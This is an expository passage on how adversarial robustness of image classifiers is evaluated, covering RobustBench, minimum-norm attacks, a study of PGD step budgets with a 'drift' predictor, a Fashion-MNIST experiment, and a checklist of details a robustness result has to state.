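RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports each network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed budget, such as 8/255 for L∞ on CIFAR-10. It excludes some kinds of defence that only make gradients useless to an attacker, and it accepts results from adaptive attacks when they lower a network's accuracy. The shared attack and budget make the entries comparable, but a network's rank at 8/255 may differ from its rank at 4/255 or 16/255.

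Minimum-norm attacks can check reported robust accuracies. Rony claimed a robust accuracy of 67.9% for a CIFAR-10 network at an L2 distance of 0.5, and the best evaluation at the time found 66.4%. Pintor and colleagues' FMN attack lowered this to 65.5%, but they used only 1,000 images, and the sampling error at that size can easily exceed the 0.9-point difference between the last two figures.

Using the same attack and the same ε for every network does not always give a fair ranking. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, kept ε fixed and attacked 42 pretrained image networks with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200. They call the number of steps the budget. Of the images it classified correctly before the attack, ViT-B/16 still classified 60.1% correctly under 10 steps and 8.4% under 200. By the same measure, DINO ViT-S/16 lost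 only 2 points between 10 and 200 steps.

Accuracy under the short attack did not predict which networks would collapse, as its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006. Huang and colleagues found a better predictor, which they call drift. It is the extra drop in the correct class's lead that PGD achieves over a single step, divided by the drop that the gradient at the original image predicts. If the gradient predicts a drop of 2 logits, one step achieves 1.5 and ten steps achieve 3, the drift is (3 − 1.5)/2 = 0.75.

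The median drift under the short attack had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss. A large drift suggests that the search is still finding better directions after the first step, so more steps are likely to help. The correlation is useful because the short attack took about 2 GPU-hours for all the networks and the long attack took 41. But drift only shows which networks need the long attack and can't replace its result.

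Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, reports a smaller experiment in enough detail to reproduce. It used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with pixels from 0 to 1 and no further normalisation. The robustness test used L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, with 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and counted the worst result from three random starts for each image. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar-looking cross-entropy curves, so the loss value was a poor substitute for counting errors. The attack used only cross-entropy, so we can't tell from this experiment whether attacking the margin would have found more errors.

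### What a result has to state

To make a robustness figure comparable with others, a paper has to state:

- the network, the test images, and whether images that the network already misclassifies count as broken, count as zero distance or are left out;
- the norm, the range of pixel values, any normalisation before the measurement, and whether the attack rounds its images to whole brightness levels;
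- the budget ε for a robust accuracy, or, for an average distance, whether it is a mean or a median, whether it is squared, and how it treats failures;
- the loss, including whether it uses logits or probabilities and any rescaling of the logits;
- whether the attack aims at a class, how it chooses that class, and whether a different error counts as a success;
- the step size, the number of steps and random starts, the search over $c$ or ε, and the total number of forward and backward passes;
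- the library and its version, with every setting that differs from the default.

The distance for each image is also worth publishing, because a reader can then calculate the robust accuracy at any ε, choose how to count failures, and combine the results with another attack's by taking the smaller distance for each image.
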